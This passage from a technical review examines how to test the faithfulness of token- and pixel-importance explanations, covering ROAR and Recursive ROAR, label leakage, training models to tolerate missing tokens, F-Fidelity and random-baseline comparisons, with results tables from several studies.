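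Many popular methods failed to beat random removal. With 90 percent of the pixels removed from ImageNet images, newly trained networks reached 66.8 percent accuracy when the pixels were selected using gradients and 68.2 percent using integrated gradients, compared with the 63.5 percent mentioned earlier for random removal. VarGrad, which scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, lowered accuracy to 10.4 percent.

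ROAR thus scores a whole ranking method over a whole dataset, using new models. It can't measure the influence of "great" in one review on the original model's output, because removing that word is one of thousands of simultaneous edits and the final accuracy reflects their combined effect. Removing only that word from only that review would barely change the retrained model. Removing "great" from every review would measure the word's value to the dataset instead. ROAR also uses only the order of the scores within each text, so scores in the right order but with badly wrong sizes would get the same result as perfect ones.

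### Redundant words and Recursive ROAR

Suppose a classifier relies on "great" in the film review and ignores "liked". A correct ranking puts "great" first, so ROAR removes it. The retrained classifier can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct ranking looks no better than a random one. A ranking that fails to beat random removal may therefore still be correct.

Madsen and colleagues address this with Recursive ROAR. After each round of training, they recompute the scores with the new model and then mask another 10 percent of the tokens. In the example, the second classifier relies on "liked", so a correct method now ranks "liked" first and the next round removes it. They mask tokens instead of deleting them because the length of a text can be a clue to its label.

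They tested the idea on the 16-feature artificial data from Hooker and colleagues, ranking the features by the weights of a linear model. The ideal order starts by removing the four features that carry signal. Recursive ROAR produced the same accuracy curve as that order, while plain ROAR did worse. However, the ideal order reflects which features carry information in the data, not how the original model uses the signal-free ones, so the match doesn't establish that Recursive ROAR measures a model's reliance on its features.

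For real text, Madsen and colleagues summarise each curve with the relative area between curves (RACU):

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta x_i\,\bigl[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\bigr]}{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta x_i\,\bigl[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\bigr]}$$

Here $p_i$ is performance after masking the tokens that the method chose at step $i$, $b_i$ is performance after masking the same share at random, $b_I$ is performance with everything masked, and $\Delta x_i$ is the step size. A method scores 0 percent if it does no better than random masking, and would score 100 percent if it removed all the useful information almost at once.

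They applied the test to an LSTM (a recurrent network) with an attention layer and to RoBERTa. The four measures were attention, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients (IG). They did not score attention for RoBERTa because it has many heads and layers, and there is no single way to combine them. Anemia and Diabetes are sets of hospital records, and the three bAbI tasks consist of questions about artificial stories. The table gives mean RACU in percent over five random seeds.

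| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: input × gradient | LSTM: IG | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 67 | 57 | 34 | 11 | 58 | 53 | 26 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 30 | 3 | 28 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 35 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 37 | 19 | −11 | −14 | 51 | 41 | 57 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 16 | 8 | 28 | 38 | 26 | 19 | 33 |
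| bAbI-1 | 67 | 66 | 71 | 59 | 64 | 52 | 48 |
| bAbI-2 | 75 | 66 | 67 | 35 | 58 | 48 | 42 |
| bAbI-3 | 78 | 73 | 54 | 26 | 34 | 22 | −28 |

No measure is best for every task and model. On SNLI, integrated gradients scores worse than random for the LSTM but best for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model. Some of the figures are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for input times gradient on Anemia with RoBERTa runs from −14 to 32. The hospital records average over 2,200 tokens and RoBERTa reads only the first 512, so the two architectures also received different text.

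Attention does well here, although Jain and Wallace found that it agreed poorly with leave-one-out on the same kind of network and the same datasets. The two results are compatible because attention could identify a group of tokens that the task requires and still poorly predict the effect of deleting them one at a time.

The number of tokens removed at each step also affects the result, because a large step can remove unimportant tokens before new scores reveal a redundant one. With RoBERTa on bAbI-3, masking about 30 of the tokens ranked highest by gradients in one step left accuracy at 65 percent. Masking ten tokens one at a time, with retraining and new scores after each, lowered it to 30 percent.

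### When the removed positions reveal the label

Importance scores usually explain a particular label, so the pattern of removed positions can depend on that label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good method marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a patch. The retrained classifier can then infer the answer from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a poor score.

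They express the problem with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the altered input $x'$, the class $C$ and the pattern of removed positions $M$,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a new model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining features, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the pattern itself. The last term can offset the second, but it falls to zero if the altered input reveals the whole pattern. An obvious grey patch reveals nearly all of it, and a mask token that appears nowhere else in the text reveals all of it.

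The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained networks on the removal patterns from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without any pixel values. Accuracy reached almost 80 percent, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

They then replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the pattern harder to detect. They ranked eight importance methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the old fixed fill and 0.61 with the new one. The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary for ranking the methods, since the rankings with and without it now correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the removal order. The version without retraining, called ROAD, took 33 seconds to evaluate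 one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Text has no equivalent of this fill, because the average of two neighbouring words is not a word. The nearest substitute is a word proposed by a language model, which has the drawbacks described earlier. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead avoids the leak by drawing masks without regard to the image or its label. Such masks can't reveal the class, but ROAR can't use them because it needs to remove the top-ranked features of each input.

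In text, the remaining words can also leak the label. Madsen and colleagues describe a sentiment task in which "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews. Suppose it occurs in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. Guessing the label from its presence is then right 60 percent of the time. If a method marks "and" as important only in the positive reviews, masking removes it from those and leaves it in the 40 negative ones. A new classifier can then label every review with "and" negative and every other review positive. It gets 140 of the 200 right, so accuracy rises to 70 percent even though words were removed.

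Madsen and colleagues saw this kind of rise with RoBERTa on bAbI-3 at 60 percent masking, and found the problem mostly on the artificial bAbI tasks. They argue that leakage can make a method look worse than it is but never better. That holds when lower accuracy counts in the method's favor, as it does in ROAR.

The shape of the removed area can also distort the result, even when it doesn't reveal the label. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photograph in a bird dataset. New networks reached 71.0 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28.2 percent when they formed one random rectangle. Neither pattern uses any knowledge of the model. Blurring the importance scores, which can't add information about the model, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. They tested only images, but masking a whole phrase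 may similarly remove more information than masking scattered words, because a new model can use the words around each gap to fill it.

### Negative scores that turn into evidence

When a method gives signed scores, ROAR removes the most positive tokens first and strongly negative ones last. In negative reviews, the word "dull" supports the label, so ROAR removes it, but in a positive review that mentions a "dull" opening, the word has a negative score and stays. "Dull" then appears in the training set only in positive reviews, and a new classifier can learn it as a sign of praise.

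Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, and argue that it helps explain why popular methods look worse than random under ROAR. Under their theorem, a feature shared by several classes becomes more informative about a class in which it survives removal if it was originally more informative about another class. This condition can't hold with only two classes, because a feature is then equally informative about both.

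The effect is therefore less certain in a positive-or-negative task. Suppose "dull" occurs in 80 percent of negative reviews and 20 percent of positive ones. Before removal, the word's presence or absence is enough to identify the label with 80 percent accuracy. After ROAR removes it from every negative review, the best rule based on the word alone is only 60 percent accurate. With two equally common classes, removal makes a word more useful only if it occurred in the opposing class more than half as often as in the class it supports, which was true of "and" but isn't true of "dull".

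The sign issue probably doesn't explain the uneven results in the Recursive ROAR table. Attention weights and gradient sizes are never negative, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) lists the earlier RoBERTa scores for the other two measures under their absolute versions.

### Keeping the important features and training less

Cai and colleagues' simplest remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. The word "dull" would then be removed early from both positive and negative reviews. Redundant features can still keep accuracy high.

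Another remedy, keep-and-retrain, reverses the test by keeping the top-ranked features, removing the rest and training a new model. High accuracy then counts in favour of the method that ranked the features. Features that the original model ignored don't distort the result, because the test removes them.

Keep-and-fine-tune replaces full retraining with brief fine-tuning of the original model on altered inputs. The most restricted version changes only the classifier head, the last layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. This keeps the test closer to the model under study.

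The table gives accuracy in percent with 90 percent of the pixels removed. Each cell lists the accuracy for random removal first and for integrated gradients second. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| Test | Good methods score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Below random | 78.6 / 97.0 | 63.3 / 79.5 | 60.2 / 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain | Above random | 78.6 / 99.0 | 63.3 / 83.9 | 60.2 / 72.0 |
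| Keep and fine-tune the head | Above random | 32.9 / 96.5 | 19.1 / 31.6 | 15.3 / 36.3 |
| Remove by size, fine-tune the head | Below random | 32.9 / 11.4 | 19.1 / 19.7 | 15.3 / 13.2 |

Integrated gradients fail ROAR on all three datasets but pass both keeping tests. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the new tests, because theory favours integrated gradients over the simpler methods they compared. That reasoning is partly circular, since the purpose of such a test is to check whether the theoretically favoured method works.

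Label leakage could also explain part of the improvement. If higher accuracy counts in a method's favor, a pattern that reveals the label makes the method look better. *Don't be fooled* (2023) reports that when methods use the true label to choose features, the chosen subset can predict that label better than the full input can. The MNIST results are consistent with such an effect. New networks reached 99.0 percent accuracy with the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, 97.0 percent with the tenth it ranked lowest, and only 78.6 percent with a random tenth.

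Hooker and colleagues had tried keep-and-retrain earlier and found that it separated the methods poorly. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a comparison that mixed signed scores with unsigned ones. But new networks trained on only the top tenth of pixels ranked by VarGrad, which did so well at removal on ImageNet, reached 53.4 percent accuracy, compared with 63.6 percent for a random tenth. This may be because VarGrad tends to select whole objects, and a compact tenth of an image can contain less information than a scattered one.

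The reported 100-fold speedup for training only the head is a calculation that assumes a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. In the small experiments, head training took ten passes over a tenth of the data, while full training took 30, 80 or 300 passes over all of it, depending on the dataset. Head training therefore processed 30, 80 or 300 times fewer examples, counting repeats.

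Training only the head takes less compute than retraining the whole model, but the frozen layers still receive images unlike those they were trained on, and a new head can only partly correct for that. For the same random tenth of the MNIST pixels, accuracy was 78.6 percent after full retraining and 32.9 percent after training the head alone.

All these tests used images. The argument about signs applies to any text classifier with signed scores, and words can be ranked by the size of their scores as easily as pixels can. Keeping the top tokens and training only the head would also work for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The accuracy figures don't carry over to text, and neither do the good results for integrated gradients. On Swin-T, an image transformer, keeping the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest gave 9.9 percent accuracy, barely above the 8.0 percent for a random tenth.

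### Familiar inputs for a different model

Retraining is meant to answer the most obvious objection to removal tests, that inputs with missing tokens are unlike the training data, because the new model is trained on thousands of inputs with the same kind of gaps. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* notes that the ROAR studies assumed this works without checking it. Retraining also means that the test no longer measures the original model. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) states that applying the results to the original model requires assuming that retrained models learn the same features. The digit images with a marked corner showed how that assumption can fail.

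Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture on a task, not a particular trained model. That may be enough for someone choosing an importance method to use with many similar classifiers, but not for an auditor who asks why a particular model gave a particular answer.

Retraining takes too much compute to be practical for most large language models. One Recursive ROAR curve in steps of 10 percent, with five seeds, takes about 50 training runs, and the importance method must score every token of the training data before each new round of removal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the compute required has limited such tests to small scales. Almost no one who wants to study a large model can repeat its pretraining even once, and outside researchers can't retrain a closed model at all.

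Fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it requires a task with many labelled examples and access to the model's weights. An analyst studying one long prompt to a general-purpose model has no such dataset. Fine-tuning on altered prompts would also specialise the model for one task, and the specialised model may use a token differently from the general one. If a suitable dataset exists, the analyst can avoid repeated training by training a single model to tolerate missing tokens from the start.

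## Training a model to accept missing tokens

An analyst can train one model on texts with randomly missing tokens and run leave-one-out on it, instead of retraining for every importance method and removal level. Gaps are then ordinary input for the model, and the analyst can still score a single token in a single text, which ROAR can't do. The pattern of gaps in the training data can't reveal the label, because the tokens are removed at random.

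Suppose half the words in the single-word sentiment classifier's dictionary are positive, and its training now includes masked copies of the words with their original labels. The mask token appears equally often with each label, so the training loss is lowest when $f(\text{MASK})$ is 0.50, and every run should learn roughly that value regardless of its seed. "Superb" and "awful" then score 0.45, "dull" 0.35 and "pleasant" 0.30 in both runs, so the two rankings now agree.

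### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training and proposed it to reduce the social misalignment described earlier. They double each training batch by adding an altered copy of every text with the same label. Each copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the original's tokens.

A shortened copy keeps its original label even when the remaining words don't support it. For example, a copy of the positive film review may contain only "The film was". The model is also trained on negative reviews cut to the same three words, so it should learn to be uncertain about them. Hase and colleagues argue that a well-trained model will give each label the probability that the remaining evidence supports.

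The training lowered BERT's accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on questions about clinical trials, while accuracy on a fact-checking task rose slightly. These figures come from the best of ten seeds for each dataset, so results from a typical run could differ.

In tests on SNLI, the sentence-pair task, this training improved accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points. It also made the removal operations nearly interchangeable. With 80 percent of the tokens removed, attention masking was only 2.23 points better than the zero vector. Some of the accuracy gain may not come from reducing artifacts, because the training also gives the model practice at guessing labels from fragments.

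### Why comprehensiveness fell

Hase and colleagues compute comprehensiveness, the confidence lost without the top-ranked tokens, as an average over four shares of removed tokens. With $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer to the intact text $x$, and $x^{(-s)}$ for the text without the top-ranked share $s$ of its tokens, it is

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s \in \{0.05,\,0.1,\,0.2,\,0.5\}} \left[f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x^{(-s)})_{\hat{y}}\right]$$

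A higher value suggests a better explanation. The companion measure, sufficiency, is the confidence the model loses when only the top-ranked tokens remain, so a lower value is better.

The table gives both scores, in percentage points, for explanations found by random search, which tries up to 1,000 random sets of tokens of a given size and keeps the one that scores best.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: standard model | After Counterfactual Training | Sufficiency: standard model | After Counterfactual Training |
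|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 84.6 | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| SST-2 | 56.1 | 49.0 | −0.9 | 2.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 55.8 | 31.6 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 42.8 | 26.5 | −17.1 | −12.7 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 32.5 | 18.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 35.3 | 22.2 | −7.4 | −6.0 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24.16 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues infer that out-of-distribution inputs had made the standard scores too easy to raise. A search for the most damaging set of tokens can select any combination whose removal disrupts the model's prediction, even if those tokens were not evidence for the answer. If training with missing tokens eliminates many of these disruptions, the search has fewer such combinations to find, and the score falls.

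Counterfactual Training trains a model to predict the original label when words are missing, so the model may also learn to use other clues in the remaining words. Removing the top-ranked tokens would then hurt its predictions less, even if the standard model's score contained no artifact. The 24.16-point difference between the two models is therefore not a measurement of the artifact.

The sufficiency scores on SNLI are better evidence of inflation. The standard model scored −1.5, which means it was, on average, slightly more confident about the best fragments than about the complete sentence pairs. The networks tested by Feng and colleagues similarly stayed confident when questions were cut to a word or two. If the retrained model had only gained backup clues, it should have done at least as well with fragments as the standard model. But its confidence in the best fragments was 15.4 points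 below its confidence in the complete pairs, so the standard model's confidence in those fragments was probably unjustified. However, no other dataset showed such a large change in sufficiency.

Some scores improved after Counterfactual Training. Integrated gradients, which do not search for damaging sets of tokens, had better sufficiency on all five datasets in the main comparison, and their comprehensiveness on SNLI rose from 34.0 to 43.2.

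The recipe suits sufficiency measurements better than leave-one-out. Every altered training copy lacks at least half its tokens, whereas leave-one-out removes only one, about 4 percent of a 24-token text. The training data therefore includes intact texts and heavily altered ones but nothing in between, so an analyst should add copies missing only one or a few tokens.

Leave-one-out does avoid another mismatch, between the removals used in training and those used in testing. It removes every token in turn, so random single-token removals in training already match it. Hase and colleagues trained on random removals but tested on removals chosen by explanation methods. They estimate that matching the two exactly would take up to 1,000 times as many forward passes in training. When they used real explanations only in the last pass over the data, the scores were sometimes close to those of standard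 models.

### Faithfulness measurable masked models

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues vary the amount of masking more widely. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 100 percent and mask each token with that probability. They call this masked fine-tuning, and they call the resulting model faithfulness measurable because one can test explanations of that same model without retraining it.

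They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five seeds each. Accuracy on intact text did not fall on average, although training took up to about twice as many passes over the data. On two of the artificial bAbI tasks, the larger model trained unstably in up to three of the five runs.

One way to check whether a model handles masks properly is to mask the whole text, leaving only its length as a clue. The model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning matched it.

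Partly masked texts have no such baseline, so Madsen and colleagues adapted MaSF, a statistical test from computer vision. It compares the model's internal vectors for a masked text with those for a reference set.

1. Run the model on validation texts altered in the same way as the training texts. In each layer, record the largest value that each vector component reaches anywhere in the text.
2. For a new masked text, find the share $P$ of validation texts with a smaller value of that component. The p-value is the smaller of $P$ and $1-P$, so unusually low and unusually high values both count as strange.
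3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, which sorts them as $q_1 \le \dots \le q_N$ and takes the smallest $q_i N/i$. For 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, the result is 0.03. Then combine the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their p-values. After each step, compare the result with its values on the validation texts to get a new p-value.
4. Combine the p-values of all the test texts by Simes's method. A result below 0.05 means that at least some of the texts are out-of-distribution.

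The paper tested models on texts masked in the order given by each importance measure, because a model could tolerate randomly masked tokens but not those selected by importance. Only models trained with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. A normally fine-tuned model also did fairly well on BoolQ. The paper attributes this to the small training set of 7,542 examples, too few for the model to forget the mask token completely. Some adapted models failed when every token was masked, probably because the reference set contained few fully masked texts.

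Passing is limited evidence, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. The reference set also depends on each model's training data, so a model trained on masks is compared with masked texts and a normally trained one with intact texts. The normally trained model should therefore fail whenever masks noticeably change its internal vectors, even if its outputs remain sensible.

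The faithfulness test is Recursive ROAR without the retraining, again in steps of 10 percent. The table gives mean RACU in percent for the smaller RoBERTa, where 0 means no better than random. "Beam" searches directly for the masking order that lowers performance fastest.

| Dataset | Gradient size | IG, absolute | Leave-one-out, absolute | IG, signed | Leave-one-out, signed | Beam, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
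| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 40 | 45 | 55 | 106 | 171 | 187 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 48 | 35 | 40 | 77 | 131 | – |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 62 | 62 | 74 | 114 | 187 | 205 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 50 | 51 | 67 | 104 | 196 | 229 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 43 | 30 | 58 | 28 | 177 | 173 |
| bAbI-2 (artificial stories) | 96 | 98 | 96 | 136 | 136 | 139 |

Signed scores can exceed 100 because masking only the words that support the answer can push the model to the wrong label, which lowers performance more than masking everything does. So the signed and absolute columns are not directly comparable. Beam is impractical for long texts because the number of runs grows with the square of the length.

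Madsen and colleagues conclude that measures based on masking are consistently the most faithful, and attribute this to the model's support for masks. The absolute scores fit that conclusion less well, since gradient size did better than leave-one-out on long film reviews and equally well on bAbI-2. The test also favours methods that use masking, because it masks tokens too. Pham and colleagues found the same advantage when a ranking and its test both used deletion. Beam optimises almost exactly what the test measures, so its high scores are weak evidence about whether the model relied on those tokens when it processed the intact text.

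The gradient results are more informative, since gradients involve no masking. Their RACU on SST-2 was 40 percent here and 26 percent under Recursive ROAR, but the second figure comes from differently trained models and a test that can leak the label. Madsen and colleagues did not run the same test on a normally fine-tuned model, arguing that unfamiliar masks would make the result invalid. They therefore have no direct comparison to support their claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful.

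### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model with up to a fixed share $\beta$ of the input missing at random, 10 percent by default. It never removes more than that share during evaluation.

Suppose an explanation marks 40 tokens of a 100-token text as important. The method normally removes half of the marked tokens, but 20 would exceed the limit of 10 percent, so it removes 10 chosen at random from the 40. It repeats this 50 times and averages the loss of accuracy. A companion score removes tokens from the remaining 60 in the same way, and that loss should be small if the explanation is good.

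Zheng and colleagues tested the method on explanations whose order of quality they knew. They took an explanation from an established method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of it with noise. A sound evaluation should rank the six versions from least to most noisy.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with explanations from a method called Grad-CAM, ordinary removal of the top-ranked pixels correlated at −0.81 with the correct order and ROAR at −0.99. Both therefore tended to rank noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity reached 0.60, which is much better but far from perfect. (These figures use 1 for the correct order, so their signs are the reverse of those in the paper.)

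Text gave a different result. On film reviews, ordinary removal recovered the order perfectly for an LSTM. For a two-layer transformer, its ranking correlated with that order at 0.94, which with six items means that one neighbouring pair was swapped. F-Fidelity scored 1.00 for both models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text models are naturally robust to missing tokens and that simpler tests may be enough for them.

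The accuracy figures support this for the LSTM but less so for the transformer.

| Model | Version | Intact | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | Original | 82.5 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| LSTM, film reviews | Adapted | 82.7 | 80.2 | 79.2 |
| Transformer, film reviews | Original | 80.9 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| Transformer, film reviews | Adapted | 80.7 | 81.1 | 78.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 photographs | Original | 73.2 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
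| ResNet, CIFAR-100 photographs | Adapted | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |

The original transformer lost 7.6 points when a tenth of the tokens were zeroed, and adaptation reduced the drop to 1.8 points. Ordinary removal could still rank the explanations almost correctly because an artifact that hurts all six versions about equally doesn't change their order. The versions are also easy to tell apart because their noise increases in steps of 20 percent, while two real importance methods may differ much less. Neither result establishes that the score of any single token is right.

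### Whether the adapted model relies on the same tokens

As with ROAR, training on gaps can change which words a model uses. If the original model relies only on "great" in the film review, the adapted model may learn to use "liked" as well, because random gaps sometimes remove "great". Leave-one-out will then give "great" a lower score and "liked" a higher one. Both scores may be right for the adapted model and wrong for the original, and the analyst can't tell from the lower score for "great" whether an artifact has disappeared or the model has changed.

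The objection does not apply if the adapted model is the one people will use. Hase et al. and Madsen et al. both intend this, and it is a reasonable choice for a new classifier because the loss of accuracy is small. The objection applies fully to F-Fidelity, which uses the adapted copy as a substitute for the original, and to audits of models already in use.

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so equal accuracy doesn't answer the objection. A better comparison would measure token influence in both models using inputs familiar to both. One could compare the models' gradient-based token rankings on intact texts, and their responses when a name or number is replaced with another that fits equally well. A few texts with a planted cue would add cases where the analyst knows which token the original model uses.

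The comparison also needs a baseline, since any further training changes a model somewhat. A second copy, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on intact text only, would provide one. If the copy trained with missing tokens agrees with the original as closely as this second copy does, training on missing tokens has probably not changed which tokens the model relies on. Comparing gradients alone would not be enough to show this, because training on missing tokens can make a model's output smoother, which changes its gradients even if it still relies on the same tokens.

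None of the three studies reports this comparison for text. Zheng and colleagues come closest, using images. Their adapted network mostly gave the same predictions as the original on intact CIFAR-100 photographs, but agreement under masking fell as they trained with larger gaps. They also compared Grad-CAM maps from both networks for a few photographs from another dataset and judged them similar. A visual check of a few maps is weak evidence, and the agreement figures measure whether the networks give the same predictions, not whether they rely on the same pixels. Still, the drop in agreement suggests training with the smallest gaps that the measurement requires, which for leave-one-out means one token or a few.

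### What is feasible for large language models

Autoregressive models can also be trained to handle missing tokens. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-2 predicted the next word poorly when parts of the context were missing, because it had been trained only on complete contexts. They fine-tuned it with word dropout, which hides random context words, and kept the ordinary next-word objective to preserve the model's performance. This method needs no labelled examples, so it would suit a general-purpose model better than the classifier methods.

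The amount of dropout also matters. Hiding each word with probability one half nearly always leaves between 450 and 550 words of a 1,000-word context, so the model would almost never see a context with only one word missing. Vafa and colleagues instead sampled contexts of widely varying sizes. To use leave-one-out on long prompts, an analyst would also need to train the model on many contexts with only one word missing.

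Training an open-weight model to accept missing tokens takes one fine-tuning run, far fewer than Recursive ROAR needs. Using the original model's own responses as training data could help preserve its behaviour, but the adapted model might still rely on each token differently. Madsen and colleagues expect masking support to be harder to add to autoregressive models than to masked language models, and leave it to future work.

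If the developer of a closed model offers no suitable fine-tuning, outside researchers can replace words with "[REDACTED]" and explain in the prompt that some content is missing. Madsen and colleagues mention this approach for instruction-tuned models. It requires no training, so the objection that training changes what the model relies on doesn't apply. But the instruction may affect the answer, so the intact prompt should include it too. Researchers would still have to check whether the model treats the placeholder as missing text or as a clue, for example that the hidden word was sensitive.

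## Testing whether a measured effect is an artifact

An analyst can still test how much of an effect comes from the edit without retraining the model. In the film review, deleting both "great" and "liked" lowered the invented margin by 3.8. The analyst can check that figure by deleting other pairs of words, repeating the measurement on other copies of the model, switching to another removal operation, and planting a word whose importance is known.

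### Removing the same number of random tokens

If deleting random pairs of words lowers the margin by 3.5 on average, most of the 3.8 drop comes from deleting any two words, whereas an average of 0.6 would mean that the choice of words matters. The random deletions have to remove the same number of tokens as the original one, because removing more tokens usually does more damage whichever tokens they are. Some tests break this rule in a less obvious way, by keeping each word with a probability that depends on its importance score. A method with higher scores on average then keeps more words and can look better for that reason alone.

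Basu and Chakraborty (2026) built the random comparison into Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE), a procedure for testing explanations of language models. They applied it to seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). The explanations ranked tokens by gradients or by attention averaged over all layers and heads. For each text, Basu and Chakraborty drew 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the explanation's set, and tested them with the same removal operation.

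Their main result is the win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation's set beats. Suppose deleting "great" and "liked" lowers the margin more than deleting a random pair does in 43 of 50 comparisons. The win rate is then 43/50, or 86 percent, whereas words chosen at random would average about 50 percent. The win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so beating a random pair by 0.01 counts as much as beating it by 3.

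Fifty sets are enough for an average over many texts but give weak evidence about any one of them. The smallest possible p-value for one text is 1/51, or about 0.02, which will rarely remain significant after correction for testing hundreds of texts. Short texts also have few distinct sets. The eight words of the film review form only 28 pairs, so 50 draws must repeat some.

When tokens were deleted, nearly a third of the English combinations of model, task and explanation did worse than random. In one short review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradients of Llama 3.1 8B selected "a" instead of the adjectives, and every random set of tokens did better.

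A correct ranking can still have a low win rate if the text contains redundant words, as happens in ROAR, or if the edit does so much damage that the choice of tokens hardly matters. A high win rate shows that the choice matters under this edit, but an artifact could still be the reason.

### Artifacts that a random baseline leaves in

Because the random sets go through the same edit, it's tempting to assume that the artifact cancels out. Only its average does.

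Suppose the information in "great" contributes 0.8 to the margin, "liked" 0.6, "film" and "really" 0.1 each, and the other four words nothing, for an average of 0.2 over the eight words. If the removal operation adds an artifact that averages 0.3 per word, the average measured effect is 0.5. The table compares an artifact of 0.3 for every word with one that is 1.0 for "The", perhaps because the model uses it as an attention sink, and 0.2 for every other word.

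| Word | Information | Measured, equal artifact | Minus random average | Measured, unequal artifact | Minus random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| great | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When the artifact is equal across words, subtracting the random average recovers the correct comparison, with "great" 0.6 above an average word and "The" 0.2 below. With an unequal artifact, however, the function word "The" looks as important as the content word "great". The win rate is also misleading in the unequal case, because removing "The" has as large an effect as removing "great" and a larger effect than removing any other word.

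GPT-2 provides a real example. On 100 short film reviews, Basu and Chakraborty measured a win rate for attention of 59.8 percent under deletion, but only 12.9 percent when they used the unknown-word token and 13.4 percent with the padding token. For gradients, the figures were 52.8, 22.0 and 21.6 percent. They attribute the drop to degenerate outputs on masked text. But the random sets went through the same masking, and if that had cancelled the artifact, even a worthless explanation should have scored about 50 percent. The damage must have depended on which tokens they masked. (The two mask tokens may give such similar results because GPT-2's original vocabulary has neither, and software often uses the end-of-text token for both.)

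A narrower baseline removes more of the artifact. The analyst can compare a first token with the first tokens of other texts, a function word with other function words, and a word fragment with other fragments. The analyst should compare a phrase with random phrases of the same length, because one long gap may remove more information than several short, scattered ones. However, too narrow a baseline hides real influence. For example, "great" would look unimportant if the analyst compared it only with other words of praise.

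### Repeating the measurement over training seeds

If training left the model's output on altered text largely undetermined, copies trained with different seeds should disagree on that text. This can be checked with the design Loncour and colleagues used, although they applied it to explanations that remove nothing from the text. They fine-tuned 200 copies of a model with identical settings but different seeds, which set the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the classifier and the neurons that dropout switched off. They then kept only copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only texts to which all these copies gave the same label. Without those two filters, scores could differ because some copies were less accurate or gave a different label.

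The seed should control all of these sources of randomness. *SIFT* (2026) varied them one at a time while retraining detectors of unfaithful reasoning. For an attribution-based detector, dropout in the attention layers caused the most variation, followed by the starting weights and then the order of the data. A check that only shuffles the training texts could therefore miss much of the variation, though the ranking may differ for leave-one-out scores.

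Disagreement is harder to interpret. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) discusses implementation invariance, the principle that functionally equivalent models should have identical explanations. Copies that give the same labels on intact texts may not be functionally equivalent, because they can behave differently on any other input. They may also have learned to rely on different words.

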